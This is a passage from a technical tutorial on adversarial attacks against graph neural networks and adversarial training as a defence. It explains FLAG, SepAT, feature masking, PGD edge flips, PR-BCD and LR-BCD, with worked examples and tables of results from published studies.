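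The experiments measured performance on clean data, and FLAG's effect varied by dataset and model. On ogbn-products, a large network of products, FLAG raised the accuracy of a GAT from 79.5% to 81.8%, while PGD training with eight steps reached 81.0%. On the arXiv citation graph, FLAG added 0.3 points for a GCN and less than 0.1 for a GAT. On a protein network, where the node features were averages of edge features, FLAG lowered the GCN's score by 0.8 points. Kong and colleagues ran no attacks, so their results support FLAG as a way to reduce overfitting but don't show whether it works as a defence.

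They suspect that the effect on clean accuracy depends on whether the features are discrete. One-step gradient noise improved a GCN's accuracy on Cora's word features, but reduced it when they first added enough random noise to make the features continuous. They offer no theory for this. Discrete features also raise a separate problem for robustness. The step sizes they compared on ogbn-products ran from 0.003 to 0.01, so three steps move an entry by at most 0.03, while an attacker who adds a word to a paper moves one entry by 1.

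There is some indirect evidence that FLAG helps against attacks. In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied attackers who insert fake nodes and use gradients to choose those nodes' features. They considered FLAG effective enough to leave out other forms of adversarial training. Under their most damaging attack on Cora, the best of the models they reinforced with FLAG and layer normalisation (a rescaling of each node's hidden values) was still 75.3% accurate. The best robust design outside that group was 61.6% accurate, about the same as an MLP. These figures don't show how much of the difference came from FLAG.

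### Training against an attack on features

A more direct test comes from Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*. They replaced the inner search with a formula. If the nonlinear functions in a GCN are left out, one perturbation of total size $\rho$ that changes the output most is

$$\delta^\star = \rho \,\frac{s}{\lVert s \rVert_2}\, w_1^\top, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\tilde d_i} ,$$

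where $\tilde d_i$ is again the number of neighbours plus one, and $w_1$ is the direction in feature space that the product of the trained weight matrices amplifies most. The size $\rho$ is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Every node moves in the same direction, and well-connected nodes move further. Averaging over neighbours would cancel much of any independent noise, but it can't cancel a shift that all the neighbours share.

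Their training method, SepAT, recomputes $\delta^\star$ at each step and penalises the change in the model's output at $X + \delta^\star$ and at $X - \delta^\star$. The table gives results for attacks of size 10 along this direction, with the sign that does more harm.

| Accuracy of a GCN (%), Mafi and colleagues | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, SepAT | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, SepAT |
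|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7 | 82.2 | 16.0 | 41.3 |
| Citeseer | 69.9 | 68.2 | 15.4 | 33.2 |
| PubMed | 78.1 | 75.9 | 40.6 | 42.6 |

Training on feature noise can therefore protect a model against feature noise, though on Cora the attack still halves the model's accuracy. On PubMed, SepAT loses about as much clean accuracy as it gains under attack. The test is also favourable to the defence because it uses the same direction that the training penalises. Mafi and colleagues did not try attacks adapted to the defence along other directions.

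The attack also allows changes that no citation network could contain. On Cora, which has 5,278 edges, the formula moves the features of a paper with three links by a distance of about 0.17, spread over many words, whereas adding one whole word moves them by 1. When Mafi and colleagues restricted the attacker to whole words, the attack did much less harm. Changing one word in the target's own features caused 13.0% of 40 targets on Cora to be misclassified, and changing five raised this to 23.0%. The established one-edge attacks in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark had higher success rates than either, although the two samples of targets differ.

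The formula also suggests a defence that doesn't need an inner attack. The damage depends on how strongly the weights amplify their worst direction. Shrinking all the weights doesn't help, as Mafi and colleagues point out, because it shrinks the margins between classes equally. An orthonormal matrix amplifies all directions equally, and Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, keeps a GCN's weight matrices close to orthonormal during training to improve its resistance to feature attacks.

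### Choosing which features to mask

When features are binary, the modeller can use the same gradient to choose which entries to flip. Removing a feature ($\delta_{ij} = -1$) changes the loss by about $-(G_X)_{ij}$, and adding one ($\delta_{ij} = +1$) changes it by about $+(G_X)_{ij}$. Removal therefore raises the loss most where the gradient is most negative, and addition where it is most positive.

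In, Yoon and Park (2023), in *Similarity Preserving Adversarial Graph Contrastive Learning*, use only removals. Their method, SP-AGCL, trains without labels by comparing altered copies of the graph, and its adversarial copy gets its features in four steps:

1. Make two copies of the graph, with features $X^1$ and $X^2$, by dropping edges and features at random.
2. Compute the loss that compares the two copies, take its gradient with respect to each copy's features, and add the two gradients to get $G_X$.
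3. Build a mask $M$ of ones, and set it to zero at the most negative entries of $G_X$, up to a budget of $\Delta_X$ entries.
4. Multiply entry by entry, $X^{\text{adv}} = M \odot X^1$.

The paper writes the budget as $\lVert M \rVert_0 \le \Delta_X$, which would limit the number of ones in the mask, but its text makes clear that the budget limits the zeros. An implementation should search only over features that are present, because masking an entry that is already zero uses up budget and changes nothing.

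Take a node with features $(1, 0, 1, 1)$ and gradients $(-0.30, 0.50, 0.10, -0.05)$.

| Feature | Value | Gradient | Possible change | Estimated effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.30 | remove | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | add | +0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 | remove | −0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.05 | remove | +0.05 |

With a budget of one, masking removes the first feature and leaves $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. An attacker who can flip entries in either direction switches on the second feature instead, which gives $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and a larger estimated increase in loss. With a budget of three, masking should still remove only the first and fourth features, because removing the third would lower the loss. A single noise step with $\alpha = 0.01$ changes all four entries and raises the loss by only about 0.0095. The estimates for flipping whole features are less reliable than the estimate for the noise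 step, because the gradient is the slope at the current value and a flip moves the entry a full unit away from it.

Earlier adversarial methods for label-free training flipped features in both directions, but In and colleagues only mask them. They worried that flips would push the adversarial copy too far from the clean one for the comparison between them to be useful, because flips considerably alter which features tend to occur together. In the toy node, switching on the second feature creates three pairs of features that did not occur together there before, while removing the first feature creates no new pairs but breaks up two existing ones. Masking thus preserves co-occurrence only in the sense that it never creates a new combination, though it makes some existing ones rarer.

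Training with masks does not expose the model to attacks that add features. Training on $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ prepares the model for the removal of the first word but not for the addition of the second, which would have done the most damage. Someone who wants a paper filed under the wrong subject can insert words from another field. Because the word lists are sparse, most possible changes to them are additions, as are most possible edge flips. If additions are realistic in an application, the modeller should include them in the training attack, or at least test against them separately.

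In and colleagues instead used masking mainly to defend against edge attacks, against which a node's own features are valuable evidence. Masking the most useful features during training forces the model to learn from the others, and they expected this to make it use the feature information more fully.

### Random masks and random noise

Random masking needs no gradient. In the toy example, removing one of the three present features at random raises the loss by about 0.08 on average, compared with 0.30 for the adversarial choice, and one time in three it lowers the loss. SP-AGCL combines random and adversarial masking, since the two copies that supply the gradients already have randomly dropped features. The random masks expose the model to many ordinary gaps in the data, and the adversarial mask adds the gaps that currently raise the loss most.

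Using adversarial rather than random noise may matter little for accuracy on clean graphs. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of noise in the hidden layers of three architectures on seven datasets. Random noise gave the better result in 11 of the 21 combinations and adversarial noise in 10. Most of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. A GCN on Squirrel was an exception, reaching 56.5% with adversarial noise, 51.1% with random noise and 50.7% with no noise.

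FLAG's gains in clean accuracy don't show that its gradient steps produced harmful perturbations, because undirected noise often improves accuracy as much.

### Perturbing hidden representations

Yang and colleagues' method, PerturbEmbedding, adds its noise to the hidden representation $H$, the table of numbers that a layer passes on, instead of to $X$. Their argument starts from one layer, written without its nonlinear function:

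$$A(X + \delta)W = AXW + A\delta W, \qquad (A + E)XW = AXW + EXW .$$

Here $E$ contains changes to the edges. In both cases the layer's output is the old output plus an added term, so every perturbation of the features or the edges has an equivalent perturbation of $H$. Yang and colleagues conclude that the older strategies are special cases of theirs.

That is true of what the perturbations can represent, but training on one doesn't necessarily protect against another. Flipping one edge can greatly change the rows of $H$ for its two endpoints and leave most other rows unchanged. Noise within a small radius may never produce a change that large, and most of the changes it does produce don't correspond to any possible edit of the graph.

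In the adversarial version, a second network, the generator, reads $H$ and outputs noise of limited size. The two networks train in alternation, the generator to raise the loss and the GNN to lower it, which avoids repeating a gradient search for every perturbation. Yang and colleagues describe the method as perturbing every hidden layer. In their experiments, they did this for LINKX, an architecture that processes features and edges separately, but perturbed only the first layer's output in the GCN and GAT.

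| Clean accuracy of a GCN (%), Yang and colleagues | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.3 | 76.7 | 87.4 | 64.6 | 50.7 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 88.4 | 78.2 | 86.8 | 59.2 | 27.9 |
| FLAG | 87.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 50.1 |
| PerturbEmbedding | 88.1 | 78.6 | 88.0 | 68.5 | 56.5 |

Chameleon, like Squirrel, is a network of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes. PerturbEmbedding looks most useful there, while its lead over FLAG on PubMed is only 0.1 points. The comparison slightly favours PerturbEmbedding because its row lists the better result from the random and adversarial versions for each dataset. The Cora and PubMed figures, for instance, come from random noise.

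The evidence on robustness is more limited. Yang and colleagues added up to 30% random edges to Citeseer and Chameleon and report that PerturbEmbedding did better than the alternatives. Random edges are a milder test than edges an attacker has chosen. Yang and colleagues also plot accuracy under two gradient-based edge attacks with a 5% budget, but do not discuss the size of any gain.

### Edge attacks on models trained with feature noise

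Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network*, compared feature-trained models with their own method, which perturbs the graph's spectrum, under edge attacks. They attacked 1,000 test nodes using Nettack (Zügner and colleagues, 2018) and a version of PGD for edges, allowing as many edge flips at each node as it had links. The feature-based defences were BVAT, GraphVAT (the virtual form of GraphAT) and latent adversarial training, which perturbs a GCN's first hidden layer.

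| Accuracy on attacked nodes (%), Li and colleagues | Cora, Nettack | PubMed, Nettack | Cora, PGD | PubMed, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary training | 5.3 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| BVAT | 12.3 | 9.6 | 23.6 | 15.7 |
| GraphVAT | 10.4 | 9.3 | 20.7 | 16.3 |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.7 | 4.4 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| Training on PGD edge flips | 10.1 | 8.6 | 45.2 | 62.3 |

The undefended GCN classified 86.6% of Cora's test nodes correctly on the clean graph, so feature noise recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to the attacks. Against Nettack, BVAT did slightly better than training on edge flips, but neither offered much protection. Against PGD, training on edge flips was far better, partly because the training used the same kind of attack. Latent adversarial training did worst of the four defences, which is evidence against the idea that perturbing a hidden layer automatically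 protects against changes to the edges.

The toy attack from the first section helps to explain the gap. One added edge shifted the mean by 0.475. Noise of at most $\alpha$ on each of the three original values shifts their mean by at most $\alpha$, so moving the mean to the boundary requires noise of 0.3, as large as the mean itself. Li and colleagues tuned the noise for the feature-based methods between 0.01 and 0.1. Their features and noise are on a different scale from the toy values, but the difficulty is similar, since training on small changes to existing neighbours does little to prepare a model for the addition of a very different one.

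The test was severe in allowing a budget equal to a node's degree, which is twice the local limit that Gosch and colleagues recommend, and some of the attacked nodes may no longer have belonged to their original class. But it was also lenient, because Li and colleagues computed the attacks on an ordinary GCN and reused them against the defended models. Attacks aimed at each defence could have lowered the scores further.

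Later work only partly supports this. *HC-Ref* (Pei, Yang and Shen, 2023) compared GraphAT with the edge-based adversarial training of Xu and colleagues under PGD attacks with a global budget. The figures below are for an attack loss that rewards pushing a wrong class above the right one.

| Accuracy under attack (%), Pei and colleagues | Cora, 5% of edges | Cora, 20% | Citeseer, 5% | Citeseer, 20% |
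|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary training | 73.7 | 56.1 | 63.0 | 50.9 |
| GraphAT | 74.7 | 60.4 | 68.2 | 59.7 |
| Training on edge flips | 77.9 | 72.1 | 67.3 | 62.7 |

GraphAT beat the ordinary GCN throughout. On Cora it fell well behind edge-based training as the budget grew, but on Citeseer it was slightly ahead at 5% and only three points behind at 20%. Feature noise can therefore give some protection against edge attacks, at least when the attacker has to spread the flips over the whole graph. A 20% budget gives the attacker far fewer flips per node than Li and colleagues allowed for each target.

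Some of GraphAT's lead on Citeseer is unrelated to attacks, since it was already 1.7 points ahead of the GCN on the clean graph. The transductive split may account for more of it. Pei and colleagues trained with the features of all nodes, including the test nodes, and GraphAT's virtual loss keeps each unlabelled node's prediction close to the model's prediction on the clean graph. This resembles the pseudo-label leak described in the previous section, and that leak may also have raised the edge-trained model's score.

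## Computing perturbed edges from gradients

Training on feature noise protects unevenly against edge attacks, so modellers who expect such attacks usually train on perturbed edges. Because an edge is either present or absent, gradient-based attacks allow fractional edge changes during the search, then convert them to full additions or removals at the end.

### Fractional edges and flip scores

Let $P$ be a matrix with $P_{uv} = 1$ if the attacker flips the pair $u, v$ and 0 otherwise. Gosch and colleagues write the altered adjacency matrix as

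$$\tilde A = A + (1 - 2A) \odot P ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The factor $1 - 2A_{uv}$ is $+1$ where there is no edge and $-1$ where there is one, so the same $P$ can add or delete.

The relaxation lets the entries of $P$ take any value between 0 and 1. A value of 0.3 gives an absent edge a weight of 0.3 and reduces the weight of a present edge to 0.7. A GCN can process weighted edges, so the loss now has a gradient with respect to $P$. At the clean graph it is

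$$S_{uv} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P_{uv}} = (1 - 2A_{uv})\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{uv}} .$$

As with binary features, this score is a first-order estimate of how much the flip would raise the loss. In an undirected graph, $A_{uv}$ and $A_{vu}$ change together, so the gradient must include both effects.

In the toy attack from the first section, adding an edge of weight $p$ to the node with value −1.6 changes the target's mean to $(0.9 - 1.6p)/(3 + p)$. The slope at $p = 0$ predicts that a whole edge will lower the mean by 0.63, and the true drop is 0.475. The estimate is accurate enough to choose this flip, though gradient estimates are misleading for some others, as a later section shows. The mean reaches zero at $p \approx 0.56$, so on the relaxed graph slightly more than half an edge brings the target to the boundary. An attack that spreads its budget over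 many such partial edges can look strong during the search and lose some of that strength when it has to choose whole edges.

### Choosing flips under three rules

Take four nodes in a line, with edges a–b, a–d and d–c, and suppose that one backward pass gives these gradients:

| Pair | Edge present | Gradient | Flip | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a–c | no | 0.7 | add | 0.7 |
| b–c | no | 0.6 | add | 0.6 |
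| a–b | yes | −0.4 | delete | 0.4 |
| b–d | no | 0.3 | add | 0.3 |

Deleting either of the other two edges would lower the loss.

With a global budget of two flips, the attacker adds a–c and b–c, for an estimated gain of 1.3. This takes node c from one link to three, the kind of change local budgets are meant to prevent.

If we also impose a local budget of one flip per node, adding a–c uses up the budgets of a and c, which rules out b–c and a–b. The attacker's second flip is therefore b–d, and the estimated gain falls to 1.0. The half-degree rule of Gosch and colleagues would forbid all four flips, because nodes b and c have one link each and their budgets would be zero.

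Strict rewiring pairs each deletion with an addition at the same node. *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also requires the new neighbour to have been two links away before the move. The best such move deletes a–b and adds a–c, for an estimated gain of 1.1. The attacker cannot add b–c, because those nodes are three links apart. After the best move, the graph still has three edges, but b has none. The move also flips two pairs at a, so it would exceed the local budget of one.

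All three totals assume that the flips do not affect each other. Flips in the same neighbourhood usually do, which is a reason to recompute the gradient between flips.

### From random deletions to projected gradient descent

Pei and colleagues trace edge-based adversarial training back to Dai and colleagues, who in 2018 trained on graphs with randomly dropped edges. This took little computation, but Pei and colleagues report that it did little for robustness and that its effect was unstable. Greedy attacks came next. They make the edge flip that looks best, recompute, and repeat until the budget runs out, so the full set of flips may be poor even though each was sensible when chosen.

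Xu and colleagues brought projected gradient descent to edges in 2019. Their attack keeps every flip fractional until the end, so it can lower the weight of an early choice that later turns out badly:

1. Start with $p = 0$ for every pair of nodes.
2. Compute the attack loss on the relaxed graph and its gradient with respect to $p$.
3. Move $p$ a step in the direction that does more harm.
4. Project $p$ back onto the budget, and return to step 2.
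5. After the last step, treat each entry of $p$ as the probability of a flip. Draw 20 random sets of flips, discard those over budget, and keep the most damaging of the rest.

The projection in step 4 finds the closest permitted point. Let $\text{clip}$ cut every entry to the range from 0 to 1, and let $q$ be the vector after the gradient step. Then

$$\Pi(q) = \text{clip}(q - \mu), \qquad \mu = 0 \ \text{ if } \ \textstyle\sum \text{clip}(q) \le \Delta .$$

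Otherwise, $\mu$ is the positive number that makes the clipped entries add up to $\Delta$. Bisection finds it quickly because the sum falls as $\mu$ rises.

In the four-node example, suppose the step size is 1, the budget is 2 and the gradients never change. The first step gives $p = (0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3)$, which adds up to 2 and so needs no correction. The second gives $(1.4, 1.2, 0.8, 0.6)$, and subtracting $\mu = 0.5$ from each entry brings the total back to 2, with $p = (0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1)$. Because the total is capped, the entries with smaller gradients shrink until they reach 0. After the fifth step $p$ is $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, which gives the same two flips as choosing the two highest scores at the start. PGD can improve on that one-shot choice only when the gradients change between steps, as they do on a real graph.

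Xu and colleagues found that PGD was stronger than the greedy attack. With 5% of the edges perturbed, a GCN's error rate on Cora reached 25.2% under the greedy attack and 28.0% under PGD. On Citeseer the gap was 1.4 points. DICE, which deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them without using gradients, raised the error rate on Cora by only 0.7 points. This suggests that, at this budget, choosing the right kinds of edges does little damage unless the attacker also knows where to place them.

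Later results suggest that PGD's advantage over greedy flips is less general than it first appeared. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with a budget of 10% of the edges. A greedy attack that flipped one edge at a time reduced the GCN's accuracy to 64.1%, while PGD reduced it to 66.2%. The difference from the earlier results was the loss that the attacks maximised.

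### The attack loss

The attacker wants to lower accuracy, but accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the attacker needs a smooth substitute. The obvious choice is cross-entropy, the usual training loss. For one node, it is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class.

When an attacker shares one budget among many nodes, maximizing cross-entropy directs edge flips to nodes that the model already misclassifies. Lowering $p_y$ from 0.05 to 0.01 for such a node adds 1.6 to the loss but causes no new error. In a two-class problem, lowering $p_y$ from 0.55 to 0.45 turns a correct prediction into a wrong one but adds only 0.2 to the loss, one-eighth as much.

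Geisler and colleagues saw this on PubMed. The attack on a single-layer GCN had a budget of 1% of the edges and used much of it on nodes that were misclassified to begin with. In some runs the loss rose steadily while accuracy first fell and then recovered almost to its clean value.

They compared several replacements, including these three. Here $z_c$ is the model's raw score for class $c$, before conversion to probabilities.

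- The Carlini-Wagner loss, $\min(\max_{c \ne y} z_c - z_y,\, 0)$, stops rewarding the attack once a node is misclassified. But it pulls equally hard on every correctly classified node, so the attack may waste flips on confident predictions that it has no hope of changing.
- Masked cross-entropy is ordinary cross-entropy over only those nodes that the model still classifies correctly.
- The tanh margin, $\tanh(\max_{c \ne y} z_c - z_y)$, has its steepest slope at the decision boundary and flattens out on both sides. If the slope is 1 at the boundary, it is 0.42 when the true class leads or trails by one unit, and 0.01 at three units.

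The table gives the accuracy of an undefended GCN on Cora-ML, which was 82.7% on the clean graph.

| Accuracy under attack (%), Geisler and colleagues | Greedy, 10% of edges | PGD, 1% | PGD, 10% | PGD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6 | 81.5 | 72.0 | 61.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 70.9 | 81.8 | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1 | 80.8 | 73.6 | 66.0 |
| Tanh margin | 65.3 | 79.7 | 66.2 | 53.7 |

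With PGD, the tanh margin is clearly the strongest of the four losses. At the 1% budget it lowers the GCN's accuracy by 3.0 points, compared with 1.2 for cross-entropy. Masked cross-entropy is slightly better for greedy flips but mediocre for PGD because of the projection. Once a node is misclassified, masked cross-entropy gives its edges no further gradient, but the projection still subtracts $\mu$ from every entry. The edges that caused the misclassification lose weight until the node is classified correctly again, and the node then oscillates across the decision boundary. The Carlini-Wagner loss has the same problem. The tanh margin still provides a gradient for a while after the node is misclassified, which moves the node a safe distance past the boundary.

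The tanh margin isn't always the best loss. When Geisler and colleagues applied edge flips computed on the GCN to three models with outlier-resistant averaging, PGD on cross-entropy lowered accuracy by about one percentage point more than the tanh margin did at the 10% budget. On the arXiv dataset, another margin loss was slightly stronger at budgets above 7.5%. A modeller can easily compare losses by running the attack with each one and keeping the lowest accuracy. Gosch and colleagues use the tanh margin throughout.

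### Why the full matrix of gradients does not fit in memory

An ordinary GCN stores only the edges that exist, and sparse graphs have few of them. PGD also needs gradients for edges that do not exist, because it uses them to select which edges to add. Software can compute a gradient only for a number used in the calculation, so PGD has to store an entry for every pair of nodes. The table gives Geisler and colleagues' figures for the size of one copy of the adjacency matrix in each form.

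| Graph | Nodes | All pairs | Existing edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,800 | 36 MB | 0.17 MB |
| PubMed | 19,700 | 1.6 GB | 1.8 MB |
| arXiv | 169,300 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| ogbn-products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |

An attack needs memory for several such matrices because the gradient calculation keeps intermediate results. On PubMed, it takes about 20 GB, or 13 times the size of the matrix. At the same ratio, an attack on arXiv would take about 1.5 TB, far more than any single graphics card holds. Storing each undirected pair once would halve these numbers, but memory would still grow with the square of the number of nodes.

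### PR-BCD: searching random blocks

The final answer contains at most $\Delta$ flips, so almost all of that memory goes to pairs that the attack will never use. Projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which Geisler and colleagues introduced, holds only a random block of $b$ pairs at a time and exchanges the unpromising ones as it goes:

1. Sample a block of $b$ pairs. Give each a flip weight $p$ just above zero, because some sparse-matrix operations delete edges whose weight is exactly zero.
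2. Run the model on the graph with these fractional flips, and compute the attack loss and its gradient for the $b$ weights.
3. Take a gradient step on the weights.
4. Project them onto the global budget by clipping and subtracting $\mu$, as in PGD.
5. Resample. Keep the pairs whose weight is still positive and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half of the weights are positive, replace the half of the block with the lowest weights.
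6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds. Then stop resampling and fine-tune the surviving weights with a shrinking step size.
7. Return to the round with the highest loss and discretise. First try the $\Delta$ pairs with the largest weights, then draw random sets as in PGD, and keep the best set within the budget.

If the block contains every pair and step 5 is left out, the method is essentially the attack of Xu and colleagues. The extra memory is proportional to $b$ and does not depend on the size of the graph. The block must be larger than the budget, because otherwise there would be no choice of which pairs to perturb.

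Gosch and colleagues use blocks of 500,000 pairs for the smaller graphs and 3 million for arXiv, with 400 rounds of resampling and 100 of fine-tuning when they test a model. One block covers about an eighth of Cora-ML's 3.9 million pairs but only 0.02% of arXiv's 14.3 billion, so on arXiv even 400 entirely new blocks would cover only about 8% of the pairs. The attack works without evaluating most of the possible flips, presumably because a large graph offers many flips that do nearly the same harm, and finding some of them is enough.

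On small graphs, the restriction does not seem to weaken the attack. In the Cora-ML comparison above, the GCN's accuracy was 64.5% under PR-BCD and 66.2% under PGD. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, although running more rounds made up for some of the difference. On ogbn-products, which PGD could not attack, PR-BCD flipped roughly 2% of the edges and reduced accuracy to below 60%, about the level of an MLP.

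Geisler and colleagues also built a greedy version, GR-BCD, which flips the highest-scoring pairs in each new block and spreads the budget evenly over the rounds. It needs no step size and was the strongest of their attacks on the undefended GCN, at 62.2%. However, it rarely reverses a flip, which they consider a particular handicap against models other than a GCN. Adversarial training usually involves those other models.

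### LR-BCD: adding a budget for each node

Local budgets change only the projection, which must now bring the weights within the global budget and within the local budget $\Delta_u$ at every node $u$. Finding the closest point that satisfies all these limits is hard, and subtracting a single number $\mu$ from every weight is no longer enough.

Gosch and colleagues settle for a good permitted point instead of the closest one. They treat the projection as a knapsack problem, in which each candidate flip has a value and uses up part of three budgets: the global one and those of its two end nodes. Their attack, locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent (LR-BCD), fills the knapsack greedily:

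1. Clip the weights to the range from 0 to 1 and sort the candidates from the highest value to the lowest.
2. Take the next candidate. If all three budgets can cover its weight, keep it and subtract the weight from each of them.
3. If either end node cannot cover it, move on.
4. Stop when the global budget or the list of candidates runs out.

In the four-node example, the global budget is two and the local budget is one. After the first step, the procedure keeps the flip a–c at its weight of 0.7, which leaves 0.3 of the local budget at both a and c. This is too little for b–c at 0.6 or a–b at 0.4, so the procedure sets both to zero. It keeps b–d at 0.3. At the end of the attack, the procedure runs once more, counting every flip as one whole unit. It then selects a–c and b–d, and the result respects every budget because the budgets are whole numbers.

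The paper gives two versions of step 3. The pseudocode skips a flip that does not fit, as above, while the main text allows part of it. The main text's version would leave some weight on b–c and a–b for the next gradient step.

Sorting dominates the running time, which grows as $b \log b$ in the block size $b$. Sorting 500,000 pairs takes about ten million comparisons, which is little work compared with running the GNN. Memory grows with $b$ as long as $b$ is at least the number of nodes, because each node has its own budget. Adversarial training with LR-BCD on arXiv used less than 20 GB of memory and took about ten seconds per pass.

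The greedy rule can miss the best choice. Suppose the candidates are x–y at 0.6, y–z at 0.7 and z–w at 0.6, with one flip allowed per node. The rule takes y–z first, which blocks the other two and gives a total of 0.7, while x–y and z–w together would give 1.2. Later gradient steps may correct such a mistake, but they are not guaranteed to.

### Strict rewiring and what it conceals

None of these attacks preserves the number of edges. Since nearly all possible flips are additions, an attacker who chooses freely among them can leave the graph visibly denser. Ma and colleagues proposed strict rewiring to avoid this. Each move in their attack, ReWatt, deletes the edge between one node and a second, then connects the first node to a third that was two edges away from it. This keeps the number of edges and the first node's degree the same, while the second node loses an edge and the third gains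 one.

They also argue that such a move barely changes the graph's overall connectivity. The argument uses the Laplacian $D - A$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. Its eigenvalues summarise how well the graph holds together. The second smallest, for instance, is zero if the graph is in separate pieces. Let $x$ be the unit eigenvector for an eigenvalue $\lambda$. To first order, and slightly rearranged from the paper, rewiring node 1 from node 2 to node 3 changes the eigenvalue by

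$$\Delta \lambda \approx (x_1 - x_3)^2 - (x_1 - x_2)^2 .$$

The first term comes from the new edge and the second from the deleted one, so they partly cancel, which doesn't happen when an edge is only added or only deleted. For the smallest eigenvalues, $x$ also changes slowly between neighbours, so $x_1 - x_3$ is small when the third node is close by. An edge to a distant part of the graph would have a larger effect.

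Ma and colleagues' experiments on graphs of Reddit discussions support this. The graphs had 2.6 separate pieces on average before any changes, 3.0 after successful ReWatt attacks, and 5.2 after the same number of ordinary edge additions and deletions. Rewiring broke 20% of the graphs into more pieces, compared with 87% for the ordinary changes. These figures measure how much the graphs changed, but the experiments did not test whether a human analyst or an automatic detector would overlook the changes.

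ReWatt is a black-box attack on models that classify whole graphs. It uses only the predicted label, not edge gradients. Reinforcement learning trains it to pick an edge, then the end to keep, then that node's new neighbour, with a reward for changing the label and a small penalty for every move. With moves limited to 3% of the number of edges, it changed the label of 38.7% of the Reddit graphs, compared with 21.6% for random rewiring. Letting the new neighbour be any node in the graph raised this to 42.8%, so the two-link rule reduced the success rate by only about four points.

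A gradient-based version could score each move by adding the scores of its two flips, as in the four-node example. For adversarial training, strict rewiring has a drawback similar to that of feature masking. Training only on rewired graphs gives the model no examples in which a node gains a link without another link disappearing next to it. A fraudster can open new connections without closing old ones, so strict rewiring suits applications where a real constraint fixes the number of edges.

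### Learning which edges to mask

A second network can replace the gradient search, as the noise generator in PerturbEmbedding does for hidden layers. *EdgeMask-DG* (Bhattacharya and Manwani, 2026) applies this idea to edges. Its masking network takes the features of each edge's two end nodes and outputs a number $s_{uv}$ between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the edge and 0 suppresses it. The classifier is a GAT that multiplies each message by $s_{uv}$ and also uses it when computing attention. The two networks train against each other in turn.

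Once trained, the masker scores all the edges in one forward pass, and its size does not depend on the number of edges. However, it can only weaken edges already in its input. The extended version, EdgeMask-DG*, therefore adds candidate edges between nodes with similar features before masking. These candidates would still not include most of the edges added in an attack, since an attacker gains most by joining dissimilar nodes.

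The method also differs in purpose, since Bhattacharya and Manwani want a classifier trained on some graphs to work on others whose links follow different patterns, such as citation networks from another source. They say explicitly that they are not defending against attacks. On a version of Cora with shifts in link patterns, they report 78.0% accuracy in the worst domain, compared with 74.2% for the best earlier method. This is evidence of robustness to natural variation, which, unlike an attack, is not chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses.

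The masker's objective would need to change before it could stand in for an attacker with a budget. It minimises

$$-\mathcal{L} + \lambda \cdot \text{mean}(s) ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. Because $s = 1$ keeps an edge, this term rewards the masker for suppressing edges, whereas a flip budget makes every suppressed edge cost something. Nothing in the formula stops the masker from removing most of the graph. Penalising $1 - s$ instead would point the incentive the right way, and passing the scores $1 - s$ through the projection of PR-BCD or LR-BCD would turn it into a firm limit.

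## Training a classifier on perturbed graphs

An attack that can produce a harmful graph in a few steps can serve as the inner step of adversarial training. Gosch and colleagues trained models this way with PR-BCD and LR-BCD under their inductive protocol. It worked well for models that can learn how much weight to give a node's neighbours, but added little for a GCN, which cannot learn those weights.

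### The training loop

The loop starts from the training graph, without the validation and test nodes:

1. Train an ordinary GNN on the labelled nodes and use its predictions as pseudo-labels for the unlabelled ones.
2. Start a second GNN from random parameters and train it on the clean graph for ten epochs. An epoch is one update computed on the whole graph.
3. Begin every later epoch with a fresh attack on the current parameters. Run PR-BCD or LR-BCD for 20 steps with a budget of 20% of the edges.
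4. Compute the loss on the perturbed graph over all the nodes, with true labels or pseudo-labels, and take one gradient step.
5. Add the validation nodes to the clean graph, attack them in the same way and compute their loss.
6. Save the parameters if this loss is the lowest so far. Stop after 200 epochs without improvement, or after 3,000 in all.

The ten epochs without attack make training more stable, presumably because an attack on random parameters has nothing meaningful to exploit. After that, the model trains only on attacked graphs, so its clean accuracy has to come from graphs in which most, but not all, edges are genuine. The final tests use at least 400 attack steps, so the attack is more thorough in testing than in training.

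Step 4 trains the classifier with the same tanh margin loss as the attack. This loss is nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so nodes with very wrong predictions hardly affect the update, which may help when some pseudo-labels are wrong. The paper's pseudocode adds the gradient of the loss to the parameters, but an implementation should subtract it to lower the loss.

### What the attacks cost

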